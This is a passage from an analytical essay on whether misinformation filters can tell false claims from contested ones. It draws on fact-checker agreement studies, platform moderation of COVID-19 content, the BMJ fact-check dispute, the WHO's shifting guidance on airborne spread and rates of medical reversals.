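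*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column with PolitiFact, another American fact-checker. Both had checked only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on ambiguous statements, those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False". According to The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, the two gave the same rating on a five-point scale to 49 of 77 claims, or 64%.

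Two people who rated claims by rolling dice would also agree some of the time. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each rating. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lim's kappa was 0.47, which implies that the fact-checkers would have agreed on about 31% of the claims by chance. Their actual agreement was a bit less than halfway between that level and perfect agreement.

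Lee and colleagues reached a much more cheerful conclusion. They collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and used software to find claims that both had checked. There were 749 matches, and the ratings were identical for 521 of them, or 70%. The researchers then read through the other 228 by hand to see what had gone wrong:

| Reason for the different ratings | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
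| Different rating scales | 98 | Snopes uses labels such as "Miscaptioned" that PolitiFact lacks |
| Different focus | 59 | Members of Congress did not get a 21% pay rise, but their office budgets grew |
| Claims not quite the same | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot; only one person died on that day |
| Different timing | 13 | PolitiFact rated the DMX rumour false three days after Snopes called it unproven |
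| Real conflict | 1 | Whether "anyone" in a column about deporting people for voter fraud meant immigrants or all Americans |

After these adjustments they counted a single conflict in 749 claims.

The raw results, 64% and 70%, are close, and the two studies differ mainly in what they count as disagreement. Lim counted "Half True" against "Mostly False" as a mismatch, while Lee and colleagues looked for a reason behind each mismatch and usually found one. Lim's strict approach had already drawn criticism in an early draft of the study, where Lim wrote that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings". Poynter (2017), a journalism institute that hosts a network of fact-checkers, pointed out that no statement was rated entirely true by one organisation and totally false by the other. Lim had split the rating scale in half, so neighbouring ratings in the middle counted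 as opposites.

The studies also used different material. Lim's draft covered statements by presidential and vice-presidential candidates, who often choose ambiguous words on purpose. Snopes and PolitiFact also check hoaxes and doctored pictures, which are usually easier to rate.

Lee and colleagues dismiss too many disagreements for the purposes of a filter. They are right to discount the 57 pairs that were not really the same claim and most of the differences between rating scales. But the 59 differences in focus are disagreements about which facts matter to a claim, and a filter has to choose between them. Timing matters too, since a filter that followed Snopes would have allowed the DMX rumour on April 9, while one that followed PolitiFact would have blocked it on April 12. Together with the real conflict, the differences in focus and timing make 73 substantive differences among 692 pairs,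 or about one in ten. The figure is rough because the researchers did not check by hand whether the 521 agreeing pairs were true matches. Some of the 73 would also not affect a filter that treated "False" and "Mostly False" alike.

How much fact-checkers agree seems to depend on the kind of claim. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study by Marietta and two co-authors that compared three fact-checkers on climate change, the national debt and racism. The fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. This is roughly what one would expect if fact-checkers do well on questions experts have settled and worse on questions experts dispute.

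### True or unverifiable?

*Beyond Belief*, an October 2026 audit by Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, addresses contested claims more directly because its annotators could label a story "unverifiable". The researchers asked language models to write misleading stories about recent events, and another model kept the ones that seemed credible and likely to spread. Two annotators then examined 150 of these stories and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false, so the models had mostly failed to write misinformation.

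Both annotators rated 60 of the stories. Their kappa across the four categories was 0.151, and every disagreement was between "true" and "unverifiable". When they only had to decide whether a story was problematic, they agreed every time (kappa 1.000).

The audit is too small and too easy to show that people can spot bad content even when they can't classify it. The annotators' perfect score is based on only eight misleading stories, all of which contained an obviously made-up statistic that one of the prompts had introduced. The audit had no verifiably false stories for them to disagree about.

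The low score may also overstate the disagreement. When nearly all the answers fall into one category, chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. In an extreme example with a related measure, Nieminen and Sankari scored zero on whether claims concerned values, although they agreed on every fact-check but one. One of them had called that claim a value judgement and the other an opinion, though both thought that nobody could check it.

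If Kanaan and colleagues' two annotators each used the four categories in about the same proportions as the full audit, they would have agreed on about 62% of the stories by chance. A kappa of 0.151 would then mean that they actually agreed on about 67%. That is still poor agreement, and the distinction between "true" and "unverifiable" is important for a filter. Two conscientious people applying KORA's rule against presenting unverifiable content as true might disagree about a large share of reasonable statements.

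### Do fact-checkers treat open questions as closed?

Some critics see a more basic problem than inconsistent ratings. Uscinski and Butler (2013) argue in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* that fact-checkers assume facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for genuine political debate about them. On that assumption, a politician who disputes the facts must be lying or close to it.

They think this assumption leads fact-checkers into several habits. Fact-checkers give one rating to a statement that contains several facts, and they rate predictions before the events have happened. They also rate claims about causes, such as whether a policy created jobs, where the answer depends on what would have happened without the policy. Choosing the relevant context is also a problem, because people in politics often disagree about which context is relevant.

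Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replies that Uscinski and Butler generalise from a few anecdotes, some of them from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also points to a study of political advertisements in which different fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts, and argues that fact-checking remains useful as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

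The consistency in that study depends partly on the method. As Poynter explains, Amazeen treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. The reason was that the organisations' scales don't line up neatly, but combining the degrees removes the middle of the scale, where Lim found most of the disagreement.

Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, makes the stronger objection that agreement doesn't establish accuracy. Fact-checkers with the same political leanings could make the same mistakes. The same objection applies to the related models that labelled Qwen3Guard's training data. But this objection doesn't show that fact-checkers are biased, and shared access to good evidence would also make them agree.

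Nieminen and Sankari tested part of the original complaint on a random sample of 858 PolitiFact checks from 2007 to 2019. In 33% of the checks, PolitiFact had given a single rating to a statement containing several claims. In 11%, it had rated a claim that the researchers considered uncheckable, such as a prediction. They still thought PolitiFact did well overall, but they did not examine whether its verdicts were correct.

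Uscinski and Butler seem right about a substantial minority of fact-checks, but their argument doesn't justify giving up on the rest. Amazeen's defence works for plain falsehoods, including ones that much of the public believes, but not for claims about the effects of the national debt or the value of the lockdowns. A newspaper can explain a doubtful "Half True" in the article underneath, whereas a blocking filter has to turn the same judgement into a yes or a no.

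### A 95% test for settled science

A filter's operator might want a way to identify settled claims without weighing the evidence. The philosopher Peter Vickers proposes one in *What is future-proof science?* (2022). He argues that a scientific claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientific community would call it a scientific fact, and if that community is large, international and diverse. Vickers says no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned.

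Even the claim that a virus causes COVID-19 fell just below the threshold. In June 2023, Vickers and colleagues asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had put this claim "beyond reasonable doubt". Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed.

Hardly anyone would conclude that the cause of COVID-19 is an open question, and the researchers suggest other explanations for the shortfall in agreement. Some scientists believe that nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt, and one participant objected that lifestyle and other illnesses were also causes. Some participants may also have clicked "Strongly disagree" carelessly because it was the first option on the screen. Lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain the shortfall, as 93.5% of the physicists agreed. An earlier attempt went worse when a question Vickers sent colleagues about the colour of grass started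 an argument over whether grass has a colour at all, according to Coda Story.

The origin of the pandemic fails the test by a much wider margin. Only 42 of the 168 experts (25%) in Ackerman and colleagues' survey put the probability of a natural origin at 96% or higher. Giving a probability is not quite the same as calling something a fact, and only 15% of the experts invited completed the survey, which also excluded China and Russia. Even so, agreement on a natural origin is far below 95%, and agreement on a laboratory leak is lower still. By Vickers's standard, a filter should not treat either as settled.

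Passing the test is a good reason to treat a claim as settled, but failing it is weak evidence that the claim is contested, as the 93.2% shows. A cautious operator could block a claim only when its opposite passes. This would protect "the virus leaked from a laboratory", but also many false claims that no one has surveyed scientists about. The test can't help with DMX's vaccination, because no scientific community studies it. The test is also slow: Vickers and colleagues designed their survey to be quick and still needed a month, while the rumour about DMX went from unproven to false in three days.

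## How platforms handled pandemic misinformation

In 2020, social media companies often had to decide within days what to leave up. They couldn't survey thousands of scientists about every rumour, so they relied on software, health authorities and paid fact-checkers. Their decisions are a useful test of whether somebody can tell a false claim from a true one at the time (premise 2 of the argument for blocking) and whether a filter can do so with a tolerable amount of error (premise 3).

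### YouTube without most of its reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to flag videos that may break its rules and human reviewers to decide whether to remove them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. When the pandemic sent many reviewers home in the spring of 2020, YouTube let the software remove videos on its own rather than limit removals to what the remaining reviewers had time to check. It knew this would remove some acceptable videos too. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy.

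TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports most of the figures below for the first two quarters of 2020. The last three rows follow from the first three.

| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
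| Success rate of appeals | 25% | about 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Appeals doubled, but so did removals, so uploaders were no more likely to appeal than before. They were twice as likely to win. That is what one would expect if the software was making more mistakes than the reviewers had. (The success rates are approximate, because some of the reinstated videos may belong to appeals from an earlier quarter.)

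The table is consistent with almost any error rate. If every mistaken removal led to a successful appeal, only 1.4% of the removals were mistakes. If the removals that nobody appealed were as likely to be mistaken as those that were appealed, about half of all removals were mistakes, or more than 5 million videos.

Half is surely too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But 1.4% is probably too low, because uploaders never appealed about 97% of the removals, and many had little reason to. YouTube mostly didn't issue strikes, which can eventually lead to a channel's removal, for videos it removed without human review. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* adds that 42% of the removed videos had no views, so in many cases the uploader had no audience to lose.

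The figures also cover all of YouTube's rules, and most of the removals had nothing to do with misinformation. Axios lists 3.8 million for child safety, 3.2 million for spam and 1.7 million for nudity, which together make up about three quarters of the total. YouTube dates the notice of its COVID-19 misinformation policy to May 20, more than halfway through the quarter. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, the company counted misinformation under "Spam, misleading and scams" until 2022, so the spam figure includes removals under the COVID-19 policy.

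Software is probably worse at identifying misinformation than nudity, which it can recognise from the picture. The published numbers are not enough to confirm this or to work out how many pandemic videos were removed by mistake, though in 2025 YouTube offered some creators it had banned under its old COVID-19 rules a way to return to the platform.

### Facebook's ban on "man-made"

YouTube's figures come from software applying rules that few people would quarrel with. In Facebook's case the rule itself was the problem.

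On February 8, 2021, Facebook announced that it would remove more "debunked" claims about the virus and vaccines, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health organisations. It added the announcement to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a page it kept extending during the pandemic. The new list included the claims that vaccines cause autism, that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine, and that "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured".

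Facebook's ban on the claim that COVID-19 was man-made lasted 107 days. On May 26, Rosen wrote that the company would no longer remove the claim, "in light of ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and after consulting public health experts.

The news about the virus's origin had changed considerably by the time Facebook lifted its ban. *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* (Morris, 2021) mentions that 18 respected scientists had called for a deeper look at the origin and that President Biden had ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate it. Fox Business' *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that three researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had been ill enough to seek hospital treatment. An earlier State Department fact sheet had described their symptoms as consistent with both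 COVID-19 and ordinary seasonal illness.

None of this was evidence that anybody had manufactured the virus, but it showed Facebook that many informed people regarded the question as open. Some of them had presumably thought so in February. Even the WHO, according to Morris, called a laboratory origin "very unlikely", which is weaker than "debunked", and outside scientists replied that the WHO had not received enough data to judge.

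The published wording of Facebook's ban did not prohibit posts claiming that an unaltered virus had escaped from a laboratory by accident. Many people remember the ban as covering the laboratory-leak theory as a whole, and AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) also describes it as a ban on posts suggesting that the virus had emerged from a laboratory.

Facebook may not have left those posts alone in practice. A classifier that went by topic would have caught both claims, and a hurried moderator might have missed the difference too. Facebook did not say in its announcements how many posts it removed under this rule, so we can't tell how often such mistakes happened. Fact-checkers could also still review posts about a leak, and if they rated one false, Facebook would label it and show it to fewer people.

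Official bodies still disagreed about the virus's origin four years later. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, though with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal source, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information that China had not provided. There is more agreement that the virus was not genetically engineered. In 2023 the US intelligence community reported that almost all of its agencies held this view.

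Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made, which is still probably false, at least if "man-made" means engineered. Facebook's mistake was to treat a probably false claim as one that experts had disproved. The argument that a platform can't wait for certainty in a pandemic is stronger for claims about treatments, which readers may act on the next day, than for claims about where the virus came from.

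### A warning label on the BMJ

Facebook also flagged posts that it did not want to remove, and left much of the flagging to outside fact-checkers. The best-known dispute about their work involves a leading medical journal.

On November 2, 2021, the BMJ, formerly the *British Medical Journal*, published an investigation of Ventavia Research Group, a contractor that ran three of the 153 sites in the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The main source was Brook Jackson, who had worked at Ventavia for two weeks in September 2020. She said that the company had falsified data, employed poorly trained vaccinators, followed up slowly on side effects, and "unblinded" patients, meaning that people could find out who had received the vaccine and who had received a placebo. She gave the journal dozens of internal documents, photos, recordings and emails. Ventavia had fired her on the day she complained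 to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Eight days later Lead Stories, one of ten American companies that Facebook then paid to check facts, rated the article "Missing Context". Facebook's parent company, which had just renamed itself Meta, defined this rating as "content that may mislead without additional context". Lead Stories chose the article and the rating, and Facebook showed the warning to its users. Meta ended the US fact-checking programme in 2025.

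*Facebook versus the BMJ* (Coombes and Davies, 2022) gives the journal's account. Some readers reported that they couldn't share the investigation. Others saw a notice that independent fact-checkers thought it could mislead people. The administrators of a private group for people with neurological problems after vaccination received a message that a post linking to the article was "partly false", a harsher rating than Lead Stories had given.

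Coombes and Davies point out that the fact check did not identify any errors in the article. The fact check called the BMJ a "news blog", stamped "Flaws Reviewed" across a screenshot of the article, and had "hoax-alert" in its web address. Lead Stories refused the journal's request to take it down. In December the BMJ's editors wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, and The BMJ's *Editors ask Mark Zuckerberg to correct errors* quotes them calling the fact check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible". Meta replied that publishers had to take complaints to the fact-checker, which had already turned the BMJ down.

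Lead Stories never said the BMJ article was false. Miller (2021), in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, explains that the company chose the mildest rating available instead of "False", "Partly False" or "Altered". He argues that the headline, which referred to "data integrity issues in Pfizer's vaccine trial", should have told readers that the allegations concerned three of 153 sites. He also objects that the BMJ did not ask Pfizer, Ventavia or the FDA for comment before publishing.

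Lead Stories asked Pfizer and Ventavia for their responses and reported them in *British Medical Journal Did Not Reveal Disqualifying And Ignored Reports Of Flaws* (2021). Pfizer said it had investigated a complaint about one Texas site in 2020, made some corrections, and found nothing that would invalidate the data. Ventavia claimed that Jackson's job had nothing to do with the trial. The fact-checkers then published what appeared to be an internal email welcoming her to the trial team, which supported her account over the company's.

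Their strongest argument is about how people read the article, and Lead Stories' *Context Matters* (2022) collects examples. The official Twitter account of Sputnik V, a Russian vaccine, wrote that Pfizer itself had falsified data. A fake news site quoted the BMJ in an invented story about the arrest of Pfizer's chief executive, and the story drew almost 50,000 reactions on Facebook. The Harvard epidemiologist Miguel Hernán called the BMJ's reporting irresponsible, because the problems affected few sites and probably made the vaccine look worse than it was.

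Readers needed to know about the 153 sites, and the BMJ could have put the number near the top. But Lead Stories denied in its headline that the journal had revealed "disqualifying" flaws, which the journal hadn't claimed to do. A professor whom Lead Stories quoted in defence of the vaccine suggested that Pfizer might re-run its analysis without Ventavia's patients, so he evidently didn't dismiss the concern. The fact-checkers also brought up Jackson's tweets about vaccine mandates and Big Bird's vaccination on *Sesame Street*, which have no bearing on whether somebody changed data in Texas.

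The two sides also disagreed about what the rating did. Miller wrote that it did not restrict an article's traffic or visibility. In June 2022, however, Meta (2022) stated that it generally did not demote posts rated "Missing Context" but was currently demoting those about COVID-19. The statement gives no start date for this practice. If Meta was already doing this in November 2021, Lead Stories was unknowingly reducing the reach of a medical journal's article.

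Lead Stories replies to the charge of censorship by pointing out that the article had 123,770 likes, shares and comments on Facebook by late January 2022. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the article already had well over 120,000 on November 18, about a week after the label appeared, so the total mostly reflects the first rush of attention. Reactions to news stories fade quickly anyway, so the total can't show whether the label reduced them.

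Still, most people who came across the article could read it, read the objections, and decide for themselves. If Facebook had blocked the article, they could not have checked the objections against it.

A case from Instagram, which Meta also owns, looks more like an ordinary false positive. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told the BMJ that Instagram had restricted its account for two weeks in autumn 2021. Users who tried to tag Cochrane saw a message saying it had broken the rules on false content. Cochrane never got an explanation, but it suspects that somebody had reported it over a review of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that many people were promoting as a COVID-19 treatment. If so, Instagram penalised a careful summary of the evidence because of its subject. Lead Stories agreed with the BMJ about this case and had already told Meta that Instagram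 probably shouldn't be blocking the content.

### The Oversight Board examines the list

In July 2022 Meta asked its Oversight Board, a panel it had created to review its moderation decisions, whether to keep removing pandemic misinformation. The Board can overrule Meta on individual posts but can only advise on policy. Clegg (2022), in *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*, explained that before the pandemic the company had removed misinformation only when local experts warned it about specific content. In January 2020 it began removing whole categories of claims worldwide.

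The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, published in April 2023, is the most detailed outside account of how Meta handled pandemic misinformation. Meta removed a claim if there was a public health emergency, the claim was false, and it was likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm. By 2022, Meta's list of claims to remove had about 80 entries.

Meta said it never judged truth itself and relied on public health authorities such as the WHO and the CDC. But the Oversight Board read samples of Meta's correspondence with one authority and found that Meta's staff chose which claims from the company's platforms to send for assessment.

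In one exchange, Meta asked whether it was false that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, and whether the claim could lead people to refuse vaccination. The authority answered that there was "no evidence" that the vaccines cause heart attacks and that unfounded fear of them could put people off. It also mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in teenage boys and young men. A removal list can't include most of this careful answer. A worried parent who writes "heart attack" after reading about myocarditis is confusing a false claim with a real safety concern.

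To apply the list, Meta trained classifiers in 19 languages and gave human moderators written guidance. The rules exempted jokes, political statements, the experiences of named people, speculation, and questions such as "Do vaccines cause autism?" The exemption for questions protected people with sincere doubts, but also people who phrased false claims as questions.

Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million pieces of content from Facebook and Instagram as COVID-19 misinformation. It restored 1.3 million of them (4.8%) on appeal. Unlike YouTube's figures, these cover only misinformation. Meta did not guarantee that it would review every appeal. The Board's opinion does not give the number of appeals, so we can't calculate how often they succeeded.

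Meta told the Board that it had changed its position on at least two claims, one about the origin of the virus and one about its mortality rate. The origin claim had never fit the rule well. Meta's own request to the Board lists five kinds of false claim that health experts had warned it about: cures, discouraging treatment, prevention, access to health services, and the location or severity of an outbreak. The origin of the virus isn't one of them. A group representing Asian Americans told the Board that people had made them scapegoats for the virus. That is a real harm, but someone who wants to blame Chinese people for the pandemic can point to a market as easily as to a laboratory.

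The wording of the list also mattered. Some entries were specific, such as the claim that distancing orders were a cover for installing 5G equipment. Others were broad, such as the claim that distancing does not help prevent the spread of the virus. By 2022 Meta was also removing claims that the virus cannot spread through the air, although the WHO had told the public nearly the same thing in March 2020.

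Other entries may have changed without anyone outside the company noticing. Facebook's February 2021 announcement listed the claim that vaccines are "not effective at preventing the disease". The 2022 request describes a claim that COVID-19 vaccines do not prevent severe illness or death, which is narrower and much easier to call false. The earlier entry may have been about vaccines in general, so this isn't necessarily a revision. The Board noted that the public list had no change log, which makes it hard to tell whether the entry was revised.

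In two earlier cases the Board had avoided ruling on truth by concentrating on harm. In January 2021 it told Facebook to restore a French post that claimed hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial, cured COVID-19 when combined with an antibiotic. The drugs required a prescription in France, so the Board doubted that the post put anyone in imminent danger. Facebook restored the post but disagreed, because health authorities had advised that people who believe in a cure take fewer precautions. That August the Board upheld Facebook's decision to leave up a Brazilian medical council's post that called lockdowns ineffective. The post recommended other precautions, and the Board suggested that Facebook send such content to fact-checkers.

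The Board acknowledged that its 2023 opinion was a compromise. It found removal justified while the WHO's emergency declaration lasted, partly because Meta insisted on a single global policy and people in poorer countries had less access to vaccines and reliable information. It doubted that labels or demotion could handle the volume. But it told Meta to reassess each of the 80 claims, consult dissenting scientists, and explain that "false" meant false according to the best evidence available at the time.

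Two weeks later, on May 5, the WHO declared the emergency over. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, the company accepted the new definition of "false" but declined to review the claims one by one, because the Board had based that recommendation on a continuing emergency. In June the removal rules lapsed, except in countries that still had an emergency of their own.

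Meta's decision is understandable from the company's point of view, since correcting a list it no longer enforces would be of little use. But as a result, Meta never reassessed its 80 verdicts, which could have shown how many were correct.

### Drinking bleach

Many of those verdicts would have held up. When Facebook announced its policy on January 30, 2020, it listed the claim that drinking bleach cures the coronavirus as an example of what it would remove. Facebook again relied on health authorities to identify false claims, and its moderators and software again removed them. Nothing scientists learned later made the bleach claim less false, and someone who believed it could have been badly injured the same day.

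Meta removed many other claims of this kind, including that vaccines make people magnetic, that face masks contain harmful worms, and that hospitals kill patients to sell their organs. Premise 2 seems to be true for these claims, since nobody needed to wait for further evidence to judge them.

Facebook sometimes grouped such claims with ones that were harder to judge. In April 2020 Rosen gave two examples of harmful misinformation in the same sentence: claims about drinking bleach and the theory that physical distancing is ineffective. The second is false as a blanket statement, but how well distancing works depends on who keeps away from whom, for how long, and what else they do. A researcher who found that one distancing rule had achieved little would have come close to making a banned claim.

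### Why nobody knows the error rate

These four disputes, out of many millions of decisions, show that platforms made errors, including with reputable publishers and after consultation with the WHO. They don't show how often, because they are well documented only because somebody complained or a company changed its mind. Journals don't write open letters defending posts that recommend drinking bleach, and correct removals rarely make the news.

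The appeal figures are also inconclusive. The 4.8% that Meta restored on appeal is a rough minimum for how often it applied its rules wrongly, because it leaves out mistakes that users didn't appeal and appeals that Meta never examined. The figure is rough because the people who reviewed appeals could also make mistakes.

Appeals can also show that a moderator misread a post, but not that Facebook's list of banned claims was wrong. Suppose a user wrote in March 2021 that the virus was man-made, Facebook removed the post, and the user appealed. Under the rule, a moderator should have rejected the appeal because the post matched the list. The removal would count as correct in the statistics, although Facebook withdrew the rule two months later. For contested claims, checking the list is more important than checking whether moderators applied it correctly.

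One could count claims instead of posts. Meta reversed or amended at least two entries on a list of about 80, or roughly 2.5%. This figure is also a minimum, because the company had not gone back to the health authorities about the rest. Counting claims also gives an obscure rumour the same weight as the pandemic's most disputed question. The two entries could account for a handful of the 27 million removals or a large part of them.

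Meta could measure how much misinformation remained on the platform only for short periods. In three weeks of March 2022, posts about COVID-19 made up 1–2% of views of Facebook posts in the United States, and about 0.1% of those views were of content that broke the misinformation and harm rules. The classifiers may have been catching nearly everything, or there may have been little to catch. In either case, when violating content is this rare, even a small false positive rate could produce more wrongful removals than correct ones.

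A proper estimate of the error rate would require a random sample of removed posts, including those nobody appealed. Independent reviewers would have to judge whether each post broke the rule and, separately, whether its claim was false on the evidence available at the time. The Board asked Meta for data that would show whether the policy produced too many false positives, and complained that some of the data it needed did not exist even inside Meta.

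## How scientific consensus changes

Reviewers who judged a random sample of old removals would also have difficulty because health authorities changed their guidance during the pandemic. A post could contradict official guidance when a moderator removed it and agree with that guidance a year later. Guidance on whether COVID-19 is airborne is one of the best-documented examples.

### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

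People with COVID-19 breathe out particles of many sizes. The largest usually fall to the ground within a metre or two, while the smallest, called aerosols, can float for hours and build up in a closed room. If large droplets cause most infections, people should keep their distance and wash their hands. If aerosols matter too, people also need open windows and good masks indoors, even when they sit far apart.

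On February 11, 2020, the head of the WHO told reporters that the coronavirus was airborne. He soon took it back, explaining that he had used "the military word" and meant spread by droplets. According to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a sociological study of the dispute, health officials in newly affected countries kept wearing hazmat suits, protective equipment was running short worldwide, and the WHO decided that it had to emphasize its message.

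On March 28, WHO posted *FACT CHECK* (2020) on Twitter, which began "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" and described the droplets as "too heavy to hang in the air". The next day, in the press release *Coronavirus* (2020), WHO called the claim that COVID-19 is airborne incorrect and asked readers to "help stop misinformation".

The WHO was more careful when it wrote for hospitals. In its March 29 scientific brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), it accepted that procedures such as inserting a breathing tube might spread the virus through the air, and it called for more studies of the air in patients' rooms. It also noted that the CDC and its European counterpart recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients. At the time, the WHO was telling the public that claims of airborne spread were misinformation.

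Meanwhile, fact-checkers were dealing with a viral graphic that said COVID-19 was "confirmed as airborne", stayed in the air for eight hours, and required everyone to wear a mask everywhere. Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported that Facebook's monitoring tool had flagged at least six posts containing the graphic. Putterman (2020) rated a similar post "False" for PolitiFact in *Post saying new coronavirus stays in the air for 8 hours*.

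That rating was reasonable, because there was no general rule about masks, and Putterman pointed out that people define "airborne" in different ways. But the post combined a false claim about masks with a claim about the air that was at least partly right. A classifier trained only on the verdict could not determine which claim the verdict was based on.

### Twenty-one months of revisions

In July 2020, 239 scientists from 32 countries publicly asked health authorities to recognise airborne spread of COVID-19. Lidia Morawska, an air quality researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, led the group, which included virologists, doctors, aerosol physicists and building engineers, according to QUT's *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020). Their letter, *It is time to address airborne transmission of coronavirus disease*, discusses a restaurant outbreak in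 which video showed no direct or indirect contact between the three parties involved. It also cites studies of influenza and other viruses that found live virus in exhaled breath or indoor air, and argues that the new virus should behave similarly.

The WHO responded on July 9 with a new brief, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020). It now accepted that short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out", but added that nobody had demonstrated it and that droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain the outbreaks.

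In its brief, the WHO applied a stricter standard to aerosols than to surfaces. It acknowledged that no report had directly demonstrated infection from surfaces either, yet it called that route likely. Its reasons were that researchers kept finding the virus on surfaces near patients and that related viruses spread this way. Morawska's group had made much the same argument about air.

*Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of the WHO's statements, shows how their wording changed after that. Suppose an operator had told a filter to block any claim that contradicted current WHO guidance. The table shows how the filter might have treated three claims at each date.

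| Date and WHO position | "COVID-19 is airborne" | "You can catch it from the air in a stuffy restaurant" | "COVID-19 is not airborne" |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 28, 2020: not airborne | Block | Block | Allow |
| July 9, 2020: aerosol spread indoors is possible but not demonstrated | Block if stated as fact | Allow only as a possibility | Unclear |
| October 20, 2020: aerosol spread happens in some indoor settings | Unclear | Allow | Unclear |
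| April 30, 2021: aerosols can also travel farther than a metre | Unclear | Allow | Probably block |
| December 23, 2021: short-range and long-range "airborne transmission" | Allow | Allow | Block |
| April 2024: "airborne" covers inhaling the virus at any distance | Allow | Allow | Block |

For more than a year, the WHO described airborne spread of COVID-19 without using the word "airborne". *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) cites an interview in which a senior WHO official admitted that the virus could be airborne and that the organisation was avoiding the term. The WHO finally used the word in *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021), a public question-and-answer page, almost 21 months after its March 2020 Twitter post saying that COVID-19 was not airborne.

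In the first week of July 2020, this filter would have stopped a chatbot from endorsing the conclusion of 239 scientists, and by the end of 2021 it would have blocked the WHO's own post.

### New evidence or new vocabulary?

The WHO's defenders can say that the dispute was largely about the word "airborne". In its 2020 briefs, the WHO called particles larger than five micrometres droplets and smaller ones aerosols, and it used "airborne" to mean that aerosols carried infection over long distances. By that definition, saying that a disease was not airborne meant roughly that it did not spread the way measles does.

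In November 2021 the WHO began a consultation to settle the vocabulary, and several of its critics, including Morawska, took part. Four other public health agencies supported the resulting report, *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024). It drops the size limit and uses "through the air" as an umbrella term for two routes: "airborne transmission", in which somebody inhales the particles at any distance, and "direct deposition", in which particles land on the mouth, nose or eyes. The WHO wrote that some of the experts still held "diametrically opposed positions" on the science. It had not yet changed its infection-control guidance.

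Confusion over the word explains part of the dispute, but "too heavy to hang in the air" was a claim about physics, and it was wrong however "airborne" is defined. Jimenez and colleagues trace the mistake to 1910, when the American health official Charles Chapin argued that diseases hardly ever spread through the air. He was reacting against the old belief that foul air caused most illness, and his view became so dominant that researchers did not demonstrate airborne spread of tuberculosis until 1962. Several of these authors were prominent critics of the WHO, so they aren't neutral, but the WHO's own documents confirm the main dates.

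Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022) includes a more sympathetic view from the epidemiologist May Chu, who explained that the WHO tends to be conservative because it doesn't want to give out information that later proves wrong. This is a good reason to wait before announcing that a virus is airborne, but it doesn't justify flatly denying that it is.

The airborne case is more accurately described as a contested claim that the WHO presented as settled, though it is often told as a consensus that collapsed when new evidence arrived. The WHO's own brief of March 29 contained warning signs.

 

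### How often accepted claims fall

The best counts of how often scientific consensus changes come from medicine, where a "reversal" happens when a good trial shows that an established practice is harmful or works no better than doing less.

*A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested a practice doctors already used. The results contradicted the practice in 146 cases (40%), confirmed it in 138 (38%), and were inconclusive in the other 79 (22%).

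*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to three leading journals and found 396 reversals in more than 3,000 trials, or about 13%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's 40%, because the denominator includes trials of new treatments, which had no established practice to overturn. Counted in a similar way, the earlier study's figure is 146 out of 1,344, or 11%.

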